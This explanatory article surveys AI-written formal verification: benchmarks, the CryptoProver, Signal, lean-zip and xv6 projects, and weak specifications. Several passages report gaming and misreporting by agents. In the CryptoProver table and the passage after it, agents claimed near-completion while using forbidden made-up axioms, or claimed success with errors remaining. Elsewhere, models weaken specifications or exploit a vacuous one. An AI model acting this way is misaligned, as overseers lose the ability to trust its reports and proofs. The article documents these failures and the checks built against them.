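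Choosing a program that is easy to prove can also be sensible. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) had a model write four solutions to each of 73 tasks, using either arrays or lists and either loops or recursion. The model then annotated all 292 programs for Why3, another automated verifier.

Why3 verified 96 of the programs at first and 154 after two rounds of repair. At least one of the four versions succeeded for 49 of the tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style, which is a modest gain for four times the work.

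These differences arise because each style needs a different proof. A loop over an array needs invariants about the part of the array it has already processed, and the verifier must also check that every index is valid. A recursive function on a list has no indices, and its structure may match a recursive definition in the specification, so that each call corresponds to one step of the proof. But it may need extra lemmas about lists. On a task involving pairs of positions in two arrays, both array versions verified immediately, while both list versions needed two repairs.

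So when a verifier rejects a correct program, rewriting the program may work better than repairing the proof.

### Starting from plain language

VeriContest has 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a description, an expert-reviewed Verus specification, a Rust program and a proof. Xie and colleagues scored each skill separately, with a single attempt per problem.

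| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the description | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Specification from the description | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| Proof for given code and specification | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| All three from the description | 6.8% | 3.6% |

The last row is close to the product of the other three, which is 7.7% for GPT-5.5 (0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138) and 3.3% for Opus 4.7. The successes aren't independent, but the calculation shows where the failures occur. If GPT-5.5 could prove everything, its product would rise to about 56%, and nearly all the remaining failures would be in the specifications. Many of those should be easy to repair, because 72% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications contained syntax errors.

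A formal specification didn't help the models write code, either. When GPT-5.5 received the specification instead of the description, its coding score fell from 97.5% to 77.4%. Models copied types that exist only in Verus specifications into the executable code. They also turned phrases such as "for all i and j" directly into slow nested loops.

The score has to cover the specification because a verifier can accept a program whose specification requires too little. In one problem, Opus 4.7 had to write a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array. The program was correct and Verus verified it, but the model's postcondition required only that the result have two entries. Xie and colleagues counted this as a failure.

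Erfan and colleagues report that Gemma 4, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced verified Dafny from English descriptions 91% of the time, but they tested only 11 problems, of which it solved 10. Gemma also received the signature of the method it had to write and could repair its answers after errors. Without this help, nearly all the models they tested failed.

Wesselink and colleagues took on much harder problems with a person in charge. They used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to write specifications, code and Dafny proofs for 37 algorithms from research papers, including one that tests whether a network stays connected when any two of its nodes fail. The human supervisor approved each specification before the proof began, and the agent couldn't change it afterward without permission. The supervisor also sometimes suggested a new approach when a proof was stuck. Many of the proofs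 took between a few hours and a few days. These results describe what a skilled person can do with the models and don't measure how often the models succeed alone.

### How one benchmark produced scores of 7% and 100%

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the perfect score in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier, and used a slightly earlier version of the benchmark with 1,007 problems. Comparing their results with those of Xie and colleagues shows how much scores depend on the test conditions.

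| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, everything from the description | 1 | 1,006 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, Verus proof only | 1 | 1,006 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, Verus proof only | Up to 10 rounds of repair | 200 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus proof only | 1 | The 50 with the longest published proofs | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus proof only | Up to 10 | The same 50 | 98% |
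| Claude Opus 5.5, Lean proof only | Up to 40 checks | 1,007 | 100% |

GPT-5.5 scores twice as high when it doesn't have to write the code and the specification. Letting it repair its proofs multiplies the score by about 3.5. Even in a single attempt, the newer model scores higher on the problems with the longest proofs than GPT-5.5 did on the whole set.

The error messages matter more than the number of attempts. Xie and colleagues also let GPT-5.5 make ten independent attempts without seeing the errors, and its score rose only from 10.5% to 20.5%. If each attempt had a 10.5% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts would have solved 67% of them, so the model kept failing on the same hard problems.

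Weaker models benefit less from error messages. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, solved 2.5% of the problems with ten rounds of repair but 3.5% with ten independent attempts. On AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny score over 15 rounds of repair, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early.

Asymptotic translated each program and specification into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Agents running Opus 5.5 then proved all of them. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check and the rest by the seventh, although the agents could run Lean as often as they liked between checks. The agents couldn't alter the theorems, and their proofs could use only Lean's three standard axioms.

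One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly removes the last digit of `cur` and adds it to the end of `res`. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes through these values:

(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

The specification defines the right answer with a recursive function. Ignoring negative numbers and results that are too large, it is:

- rev(0, r) = r
- rev(c, r) = rev(c ÷ 10 without the remainder, 10 × r + the last digit of c), if c > 0

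The agent's invariant was that rev(cur, res) equals the right answer. This is true at the start, because the right answer is defined as rev(123, 0). Each pass through the loop performs one step of the definition, so rev(cur, res) stays the same. At the end cur is 0 and rev(0, res) is res, so the program returns the right answer. The agent took about two minutes and three official checks to turn this idea into about 150 lines of Lean.

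As with Apple's proofs, the result depends on the translation. A conversion program translated 768 of the specifications, and AI agents translated the other 239. Asymptotic confirmed 658 of the translations by running the benchmark's own tests on them. It reviewed many of the rest individually, but reports reviewing only a sample of 20 from each of two groups that together contain 178 specifications. It found no errors in these reviews. The rerun with Verus needed no translation and succeeded 49 times out of 50, which makes the perfect score more believable.

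These results also suggest that Lean is now less of an obstacle for the best models. The AlgoVeri scores come from older models, which had to write the code as well as the proofs. In a smaller trial by Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts at ten of the Lean theorems, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten under most settings. Low scores from even a year ago are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

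### Could the models have seen the answers?

Models train on public text that may include a benchmark's solutions, so they may reproduce them from memorized training data. This is a concern for DafnyBench because many of its programs came from GitHub with their annotations in place.

VeriContest's problems and ordinary solutions are public too, which may help explain the very high scores for code. Its proofs were new when it appeared in May 2026, after the release of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Xie and colleagues checked the benchmark against a public collection of Rust code for identical sequences of ten tokens (words, numbers or punctuation marks). On average, 28% of the sequences in the code also occurred in the collection, compared with 0.7% of those in the proofs.

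That comparison can't rule out copying by later models. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 5.5, which is newer than the benchmark, may have seen the published Verus proofs before writing its own. Copying is less likely to explain their Lean results, because they say nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before. The model might still have remembered a useful invariant from a Verus proof, and in the digit-reversing example its invariant is essentially the same as the published one. But that invariant is a natural choice and only a small part of the 150 lines of Lean.

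Memorization is a less serious problem here than in most tests of AI, because a proof that a model copied is still valid. But the score may overstate how well the model would do on new software, for which there is no proof to copy. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their result will carry over to their customers' code, whose specifications people have to write from scratch.

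### Verifying several functions together

Most of these benchmarks test one short program at a time. Real software consists of many functions that depend on each other, and success on each one separately doesn't guarantee success on the whole. If a model had a 90% chance of verifying each function, and the successes were independent, it would verify all the functions in a 12-function module only about 28% of the time.

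Each function's postcondition also has to be strong enough for its callers, because a caller's proof can use only the postconditions of the functions it calls. If a postcondition is true but too weak, the function's own proof can succeed while the caller's proof fails. The model must then work out that the fault is in the called function, although the error message appears in the caller.

*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) tested an AI system on 11 data-structure modules in Rust. The system received the code and unit tests, and had to write both the specifications and the proofs for Verus. It completed 10 of the 11 modules and verified 128 of the 129 functions.

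One module was a ring buffer, a fixed-size array where new items go in at one position, the tail, and old ones come out at another, the head. When either position reaches the end of the array, it returns to the start. The system had to find an invariant for the whole data structure, in this case that the array isn't empty and that head and tail are both valid positions in it. As in seL4, every function must preserve the invariant, so a bad choice of invariant can make all the proofs fail.

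The system also had to choose a mathematical description of the buffer. A good choice is the sequence of stored items in order, because adding an item simply extends the sequence. The model sometimes copied the raw fields instead. Verus accepts this, but every specification must then include the arithmetic for wrapping around the end of the buffer.

The unit tests helped catch weak postconditions. Verus had to prove the assertions in the tests from the specifications alone, and when it couldn't, the system revised the specifications. For instance, if a test adds 7 to an empty buffer and asserts that it gets 7 back, Verus can't prove the assertion from a specification that guarantees only that the buffer is no longer empty.

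This is encouraging, but 11 modules is a small sample, and Sun and colleagues took some of them from Verus's own examples. In AlgoVeri, Zhao and colleagues found that models have trouble with more complicated structures such as red-black trees, which are search trees that stay balanced by following rules about the colours of their nodes. Models can often prove that one rearrangement of such a tree keeps its items in order. Proving a complete insertion is much harder, because it requires showing that the whole tree is still balanced. The models they tested had similar trouble with graph algorithms, where a proof may have to keep track of every node the program has visited.

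## Has AI produced verified software of practical use?

AI agents have written proofs about code that people depend on, but so far only for a few components. One is Microsoft's ML-KEM code, described above. Another is the code that the messaging app Signal uses to agree on encryption keys and keep changing them. Google DeepMind announced a proof about that code in November 2026. In nearly every documented case, people decided what to prove and the AI system wrote the proof.

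### How Claude built lean-zip

Lean-zip is the compression library whose unverified archive parser crashed in Gopinathan's tests. It began as an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the work in the essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* Morrison gave the job to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, with little guidance and no special tools. It had four steps:

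1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the C library zlib, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. Claude proved theorems about the Lean version.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem is the round-trip guarantee that Gopinathan quoted: decompress(compress(d, level)) = d for any data d shorter than 1,024³ bytes. Claude also proved round-trip guarantees for two related formats, raw DEFLATE and gzip.

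The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only if the function is certain to stop, and a common way to ensure this is to give it a counter, called fuel, that goes down at every step. If the fuel runs out, the function fails. A proof that decompression succeeds must therefore show that the fuel lasts, and Claude chose a data size limit that guaranteed this. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In a later version of the theorem, shown in slides from the Lean FRO, the caller chooses the maximum size. This is useful because a tiny malicious file can otherwise expand until it fills the computer's memory.

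The theorem doesn't show that lean-zip works with other zlib programs. For example, a zlib file ends with a four-byte checksum, most significant byte first. If Claude had reversed the byte order in both the compressor and the decompressor, every round trip would still return the original data, so the theorem would hold, but other programs would reject lean-zip's files as corrupt. A proof of compatibility would need a formal version of the zlib standard and a theorem that lean-zip follows it. De Moura's main evidence is the test suite, which he says confirmed that the two libraries behave the same. That claim is too strong, because the tests cover only some inputs.

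The theorem also doesn't cover speed or how much smaller the files get. De Moura gives no figures for the time or cost of the experiment. The proofs are about a new program in Lean, so they don't apply to the C library, which many systems still run.

Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, took on the harder task of verifying existing C code. Liblzma is the library behind the xz compression format. Agents proved 22 theorems showing that parts of its decoder are memory-safe and, if they finish, return what the specification requires. People controlled the specifications, and Rocq checked the proofs. The main decoding function alone took 1,595 agent sessions. The work also exposed undefined behaviour when the decoder receives no input.

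### Did AI verify Signal in half a day?

Inc. Russia incorrectly reported that an AI tool had verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months. The tool did not verify Signal's protocol, but the time and cost are right.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong et al., 2026) describes how a tool called CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for arithmetic on Curve25519. Signal uses this library, but CryptoProver did not verify the Signal protocol, a much larger set of rules about which keys two phones create, exchange and delete. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI model fees.

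The five-month figure comes from an earlier proof of the same library in the same verifier, Verus. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes that project and notes that the Tor anonymity network uses the library too. So the two projects verified the same code with the same checker, but CryptoProver started with much more of the work done. People gave it:

- the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions
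- formal definitions of the arithmetic
- a collection of facts about that arithmetic, including 48 axioms, which the proof may use without proving them
- the order in which to tackle the modules

CryptoProver had to write all the specifications and proofs in between. Sun and colleagues call the two durations "not directly comparable", both because of the head start and because the five months are calendar time, not hours worked. The team had also tuned CryptoProver on this library. They expect it saves a lot of human work, but they didn't measure how much.

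The paper also reports less successful runs:

| Run | Time | Fees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, which received the internal specifications too | 52.2 hours | $1,452 | The agent reported 97.1% complete, but 16 of its proofs were bad |
| CryptoProver with Claude Fable 5 | 11.4 hours | $467 | Complete |
| CryptoProver with Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 hours | $857 | Complete |
| Claude Fable 5 without CryptoProver's checks and tools | 7.4 hours | $1,117 | The agent claimed success with 7 errors remaining |

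Of the 16 bad proofs, 5 broke proofs in other modules and 11 relied on axioms that the agent had made up, although its instructions forbade new axioms. The worst of these axioms was that any string of bytes is the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. CryptoProver now automatically rejects new axioms, changes to the specification, and attempts to recover the original proof from the project's history. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so its earlier cheating was not due to a lack of ability.

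There is good evidence that the final proof is genuine. A clean installation of Verus accepted it, with no changes to the executable code and no new axioms. The proof is less than half as long as the human one, and 108 of its 196 proof functions have no counterpart in the human proof, so the agent didn't simply reproduce the earlier work. The code and experiment records are public. Sun and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the paper, are also affiliated with &Truth, a company that hopes to sell automated verification.

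A smaller result in the paper had no such head start, because there was no earlier proof. CryptoProver verified an implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, in 15 minutes for $4.14. People had first written a formal version of the cipher's published standard and checked it independently. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors.

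### Signal Shot and DeepMind's proof

The project that does aim to verify Signal's protocol is Signal Shot, which the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the Lean FRO announced in Paris on 20 April 2026. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, described it as a challenge to the community. The goal is to verify both the protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presented the stages:

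- **1A:** Prove that the protocols are secure as abstract designs, given a model of what an attacker can do.
- **1B:** Translate Rust functions into Lean with Aeneas, the tool Microsoft uses for SymCrypt, and prove that each function meets its specification.
- **2:** Connect the two, so that the security proofs apply to the code.
- **3A and 3B:** Extend the proofs to the management of sessions and to combinations of protocols.

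People write the specifications, and coding agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that a proof is correct, while people check that it is readable and easy to maintain. In April the project was still asking volunteers to supply specifications and proofs for individual functions.

Seven months later, DeepMind announced a result that overlaps heavily with the earlier one. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code. The work took four weeks. The team had some help because Signal had already verified smaller portions of the code, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

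The proof covers two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people establish a shared secret even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet changes the key for every message. A thief who steals one key can't use it to work out earlier ones. The phones also regularly mix in new secrets, so a thief who loses access to a phone soon can't read new messages. DeepMind's theorems state that messages stay confidential and authentic, including before and after certain thefts of keys.

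According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs. Other agents audited the result and marked 1% of it for people to examine.

The proof is about the compiled program for 64-bit ARM processors, so nobody has to trust the Rust compiler. In return, the agents had to define in Lean what each processor instruction does. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million connecting it to the machine instructions. (The summary of DeepMind's own announcement says only "over three million".)

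Libnanews' *Signal* reports that all this rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions that users must trust. That is far shorter than the proof, but three times as long as the C code of the seL4 kernel. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptography works. This assumption presumably covers Curve25519 arithmetic. If so, CryptoProver and AlphaProof Code have each proved something that the other has not. Nobody has joined the two proofs, which use different tools and cover different kinds of code, one Rust source and the other machine code.

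The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. They also put two already fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure, so the specifications are at least strong enough to rule out those two bugs.

This is the strongest case so far of AI verifying production code, because people already use the software, the properties matter to them, and the proof extends to the compiled program. Kohli and Chaudhuri say nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol, with or without AI. Signal's chief technology officer welcomed the result, but that isn't an independent audit. DeepMind said it would release the specifications and proof, which would let others audit the result.

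DeepMind did the work for free and Google would not disclose the cost, so it is unknown whether Signal could have afforded it. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app, so the theorems would still hold if someone added code that copied messages before encryption. Chaudhuri told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

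### An operating system kernel in 102 days

The best-documented large project is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used the coding agent Claude Code to verify xv6's 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days, including the time they spent building a new framework for the proof. The kernel isn't a product, but verifying it is closer to verifying ordinary software than most of the cryptographic cases are.

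Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification. It runs on several processors at once, allows interrupts inside the kernel, and has a file system that must survive a power cut at any moment. The proof covers all of these features and extends to the bytes of the compiled kernel.

One of the main results is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the screen can show only `hello world` or one of a list of errors, such as running out of memory. To prove this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed the whole kernel to work, along with the programs that start the system and read commands. The theorem also covers files after a restart. If the user saves the word "again" in a file, cuts the power and searches the file later, the search must find "again".

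The theorem rules out wrong output but does not require any output, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run the system and see that it responds. They have not yet proved that programs keep making progress. They also have not proved that information can't leak from one program to another, which the seL4 team did prove for its kernel.

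The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 lines for every line of code. The ratio for seL4 was 23. Rocq checked the proofs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to read them, but they designed the overall method and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. If both had worked on the project full time, their labour would have totalled a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The theorems are too different for an exact comparison, but such a gap is hard to explain without a large contribution from the agents.

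The project also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official RISC-V processor model that the proof relies on.

### Repairing and translating old proofs

Agents have an easier job when someone has already worked out why the code is correct. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, the company that develops SPARK. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved some code for copying data safely between areas of memory. The code hadn't changed, but the new version of SPARK's prover searches for proofs differently and could no longer complete the proof.

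Ochem knew he could fix the proof by finding the checks that failed, allowing more time for some and adding hints for others, but he estimated that this would take several days. Instead, he gave an agent the code, the tools, his old blog post about the proof and a few suggestions. The agent repaired the proof in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover. He then asked for a proof that was easier to check, and the agent reduced the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120.

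This is AdaCore's account of its own product, and nobody else appears to have confirmed the saving. The "several days" is an estimate, because Ochem never did that work. But the repairs are public, so anyone with SPARK can run them.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a larger job of the same kind, in which coding agents working in parallel ported the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks. The agents could follow a proof that people had already completed in Coq.

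New proofs seem to benefit less from AI. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who is now chief scientist at &Truth, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use memory unsafely. According to the Lean FRO's slides, the work took 27 working days, four or five times as fast as the estimated five to six months without AI. One part, about calls between functions, took two days. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas.

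### Claims from Harmonic and &Truth

Several companies now promise to do this work for customers. Harmonic, which has raised $295 million, first developed its Aristotle system to prove mathematical theorems. On 27 October 2026 it said that Aristotle could also verify software in C and chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. According to CNA, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle took four hours to recreate some of the software that controls the laboratory's reactor. Aristotle was given a single research paper and a 254-word prompt.

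The report doesn't include the specification, the theorem or any indication that the new software has controlled the reactor. A proof could show that the code follows the equations in the research paper, but experiments would still be needed to test whether those equations describe the plasma. Nobody outside Harmonic and DIII-D appears to have confirmed the claim. Inc. Russia also reports that chip makers including Nvidia are testing Aristotle, but Nvidia's venture capital arm is an investor in Harmonic.

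&Truth, whose co-founder and co-chief executive is Barrett, has raised $70 million and wants to automate verification for every programming language. Cade Metz of The New York Times writes that &Truth and others, including Axiom and Logical Intelligence, are building systems that could verify software in hours or days instead of the years it takes experts. His article describes what these companies hope to do and reports no finished product that customers have used. The closest thing to public evidence for &Truth's claim is the CryptoProver paper, which supports "hours" for one library after people have written the contracts.

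### How close is this to a database or a browser?

De Moura says zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system, because it performs one step at a time and has a clear published standard. Signal's protocol and ChaCha20 also have published descriptions. Sun and colleagues say they chose both libraries partly because the libraries suited the experiment, and that the results may overstate how well CryptoProver would do on an unfamiliar library.

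A database is probably the nearest of the harder targets. De Moura would like a verified version of SQLite, the database inside every smartphone, with proofs that a crash can't corrupt the data and that nobody reads a half-finished change. These properties are easy to state, and the xv6 project has shown that agents can handle crashes and concurrency in a small system. Size is the bigger problem. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, a database with 150,000 lines of code would need 36 million lines of proof. The true number could be higher, because each new function may have to preserve invariants throughout the program. A database also has to be fast, and the fast version of lean-zip was the part left unfinished.

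Browsers have millions of lines of code and must handle even the many web pages that break the standards. A business application may have no written standard, and Metz notes that its designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. Agents don't remove the work of writing a specification. DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on specifications, even for a protocol that experts had studied for years.

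Business software also changes constantly, but most of these projects verified a single version of a program. Sun and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can maintain the generated proofs as the library develops. Microsoft's SymCrypt team has made the most progress on this problem, since the Lean FRO reports that its proofs stay current as programmers optimise the code for new processors. As with Galois's proofs for AWS, though, the specification stays fixed while the code changes, which is rare in business software.

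## How can anyone tell that the specification is right?

No proof can show that a specification matches what its user wanted, because a proof derives one formal statement from others, and a wish isn't a formal statement. If the user writes the wish in a formal language, the result is another specification, which may also be wrong.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with two sets. U is the set of programs that the user would accept, and S is the set of programs that meet the specification. A verifier can show that a program is in S, but no tool can test whether it is in U, because U exists only in the user's head. Even a good specification usually allows some programs outside U, because people leave out details. Someone who asks for a program to "create a file at /some/path" hasn't said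 who should own the file, though they may well care.

A proof can show that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification is right. The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls this second problem the gap between the world and the specification.

### When one model writes the specification, the code and the proof

If different people write the specification and the code, each is a partial check on the other. When the two groups understand the task differently, the proof fails and somebody looks into it. Apple found the missing step in its ML-DSA code this way, since its engineers wrote the code but the specification came from a published standard.

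A model that writes both the specification and the program can make the same mistake in each if it misreads the request. Suppose a user asks for "the biggest value" in an array and means the one farthest from zero, which for [5, −9, 7] is −9. The model may specify the ordinary maximum, write `Max` and prove that it meets that specification. The verifier will accept the proof, even though `Max` returns 7.

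Trial and error can make this worse. When the verifier rejects an attempt, the model can repair the code, repair the proof or weaken the specification, and weakening is often the least work. If a person supplied the contract, comparing the model's version with the original shows whether the model changed it. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers compared each answer with the file the model had received, to make sure the model wasn't proving a different and possibly trivial property. This comparison isn't possible when the model wrote the contract itself.

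Models can also exploit a weak specification that they didn't write. Bursuc and colleagues give an example from an older benchmark, where the program has to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires the result to be sorted and adds this condition for every number x:

x is in the result if and only if (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result).

The model returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. An empty result satisfies the condition because both sides are false for every x, since no x is in the result and no x occurs in it exactly once. For the input [5, 3, 5], the condition allows [3] and [5] as well as the right answer, [3, 5]. To repair the condition, the writer has to split it in two: x is in the result if and only if x is in the input, and no x occurs in the result more than once.

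Some projects now leave nearly everything to the model. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that read a codebase, choose what to specify and prove it. They produced over 1,200 theorems about three projects and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but they sensibly point out that anyone can confirm a bug by running the program. Somebody still has to read the theorems to know what they prove about the rest of the code.

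### Repairing a specification for the largest element

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how little a verified program may have to do. Their example is the largest-element task with a single postcondition, which in the notation of `Max` is:

```
ensures m >= 0
```

A method whose whole body is `m := 0;` satisfies this specification, so Dafny verifies a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. Such a specification is vacuous, meaning so weak that wrong programs satisfy it. This one is also too strict, because its postcondition forbids −3, the largest element of [−5, −3]. Dafny would therefore reject the correct `Max`.

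The first repair replaces the postcondition with the requirement that `m` occur in the array. This rules out 0 for [5, 3, 7], but a method that always returns the first element, here 5, still passes. The second repair adds the requirement that no element exceed `m`, which leaves 7 as the only allowed answer. The table shows which answers each version allows for this array.

| Postcondition | 0 | 5 | 7 | 100 |
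|---|---|---|---|---|
| `m` is not negative | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `m` occurs in the array | – | Allowed | Allowed | – |
| No element exceeds `m` | – | – | Allowed | Allowed |
| `m` occurs in the array and no element exceeds it | – | – | Allowed | – |

The last version allows only one answer for any array. If two values satisfied it, each would occur in the array and neither could exceed the other, so they would be equal. Proving this is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the specification is right. Some correct specifications allow several answers, as when a route planner may return any of the shortest routes. A specification can also allow exactly one answer and that answer can be wrong, as it would be for the user who expected −9.

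Preconditions can be wrong too. If no input satisfies the precondition, any program passes, because the proof has no inputs to cover. A milder mistake is to require an array of exactly three elements, which leaves the program's behaviour on arrays of other lengths unverified. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), one model made the opposite mistake and omitted a requirement that the array not be empty. This did no harm because the code handled empty arrays safely.

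### How often is the specification missing or weak?

Vempaty and colleagues measured how much the label "verified" guaranteed in two code-generation systems that ran on Claude Opus 4.7. In both, the model writes a program in Dafny, and a compiler translates it into another language once Dafny's verifier has accepted it.

The first system was their reproduction of a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. They ran the reproduction ten times on each task in three sets of Python problems, the best known of which is HumanEval, with 164 short tasks. They counted how many accepted programs had any postcondition. They also applied a stricter test, which requires at least one postcondition to mention a predicate or function from a separate specification file. This test checks only names, so it takes less than a hundredth of a second.

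| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted nearly all the programs, but for about nine in ten it proved nothing about the result. It checked only other properties, such as that the program terminates and doesn't read outside its arrays.

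The cause was probably the prompt. Li and colleagues' prompt gives the model an example method with no postcondition, followed by a list of expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied the pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of summarizing the pipeline with Dafny's acceptance rate, rather than the pipeline itself.

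A specification can be complete and still fail the test behind the 1.9% figure. The version of `Max` at the start of this article would fail, because it writes out both of its postconditions in full instead of mentioning a separate predicate. So the 98% of HumanEval programs that failed did not all have empty specifications. A worthless specification can also pass, if its author defines a predicate that is always true and mentions it by name. The 94.7% of programs with no postcondition at all is the safer figure.

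The second system was Vempaty and colleagues' own. It delivers only programs whose components all pass the naming test. They ran it on two sets of Rust problems, then ran the fully verified programs on tests the model had not seen.

| Problems | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| The LeetCode part of VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

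A weak specification is the most obvious explanation for a failure, but Vempaty and colleagues warn that the cause could also be the translation into Rust, the code that runs the tests, a mistake in the tests, or a shortage of time or memory. They did not sort the failures by cause.

These percentages may also understate the problem, since a weak specification does no visible harm if the program happens to be right. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's own checks, which include checks on the precondition and postcondition. Most of the other 59% presumably had working code but a faulty specification, since they had already passed the hidden tests. A faulty specification matters once someone changes the code and relies on the verifier to catch mistakes.

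The whole study used one model, and the team was measuring its own product. There is similar evidence from other work, though. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites VeriAct, a study by Misu and colleagues, which found that Dafny specifications accepted by the verifier were often wrong in meaning.

### Trying the specification on known answers

The most direct remedy is to run the postcondition itself. Post2Exe, which Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest, converts a postcondition into a program that checks whether it allows a given output for a given input. The tool then runs this program on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the input [5, 3, 7], the postcondition `m >= 0` allows the correct output, 7, but it also allows the incorrect output 0, so it fails.

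The wrong outputs are essential, because the specification that accepted the empty list would have passed any number of tests with right answers. Tests with right answers can catch specifications that are too strict or mistaken. For instance, a test on the number 0 would have caught the wrong constant in Cryspen's ML-KEM specification.

The method misses any error that the chosen outputs don't expose. If the only wrong answers listed for [5, 3, 7] are 3 and 5, a specification that requires only that no element exceed `m` will pass, although it allows 100. Some postconditions can't be converted into a program, for example because they refer to infinitely many values. Xie and colleagues gave 152 of these to two expert reviewers, who at first agreed on 131. The tests and the reviewers found incomplete postconditions at similar rates, 7.0% and 8.6%. In one case, the repair was to change "if"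 to "if and only if". The difference is easy to overlook, but "if the program returns a route, the route is valid" allows a program that never returns one.

A verifier can also check this kind of test without running any code, as VeriStruct did when it used unit tests to catch weak postconditions. In the study of automatically generated specifications, people supplied assertions about particular calls, and Dafny had to accept some of these assertions and reject others. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one postcondition that wrongly allowed results below −1. Dafny still verified the method, but the test assertions exposed the mistake.

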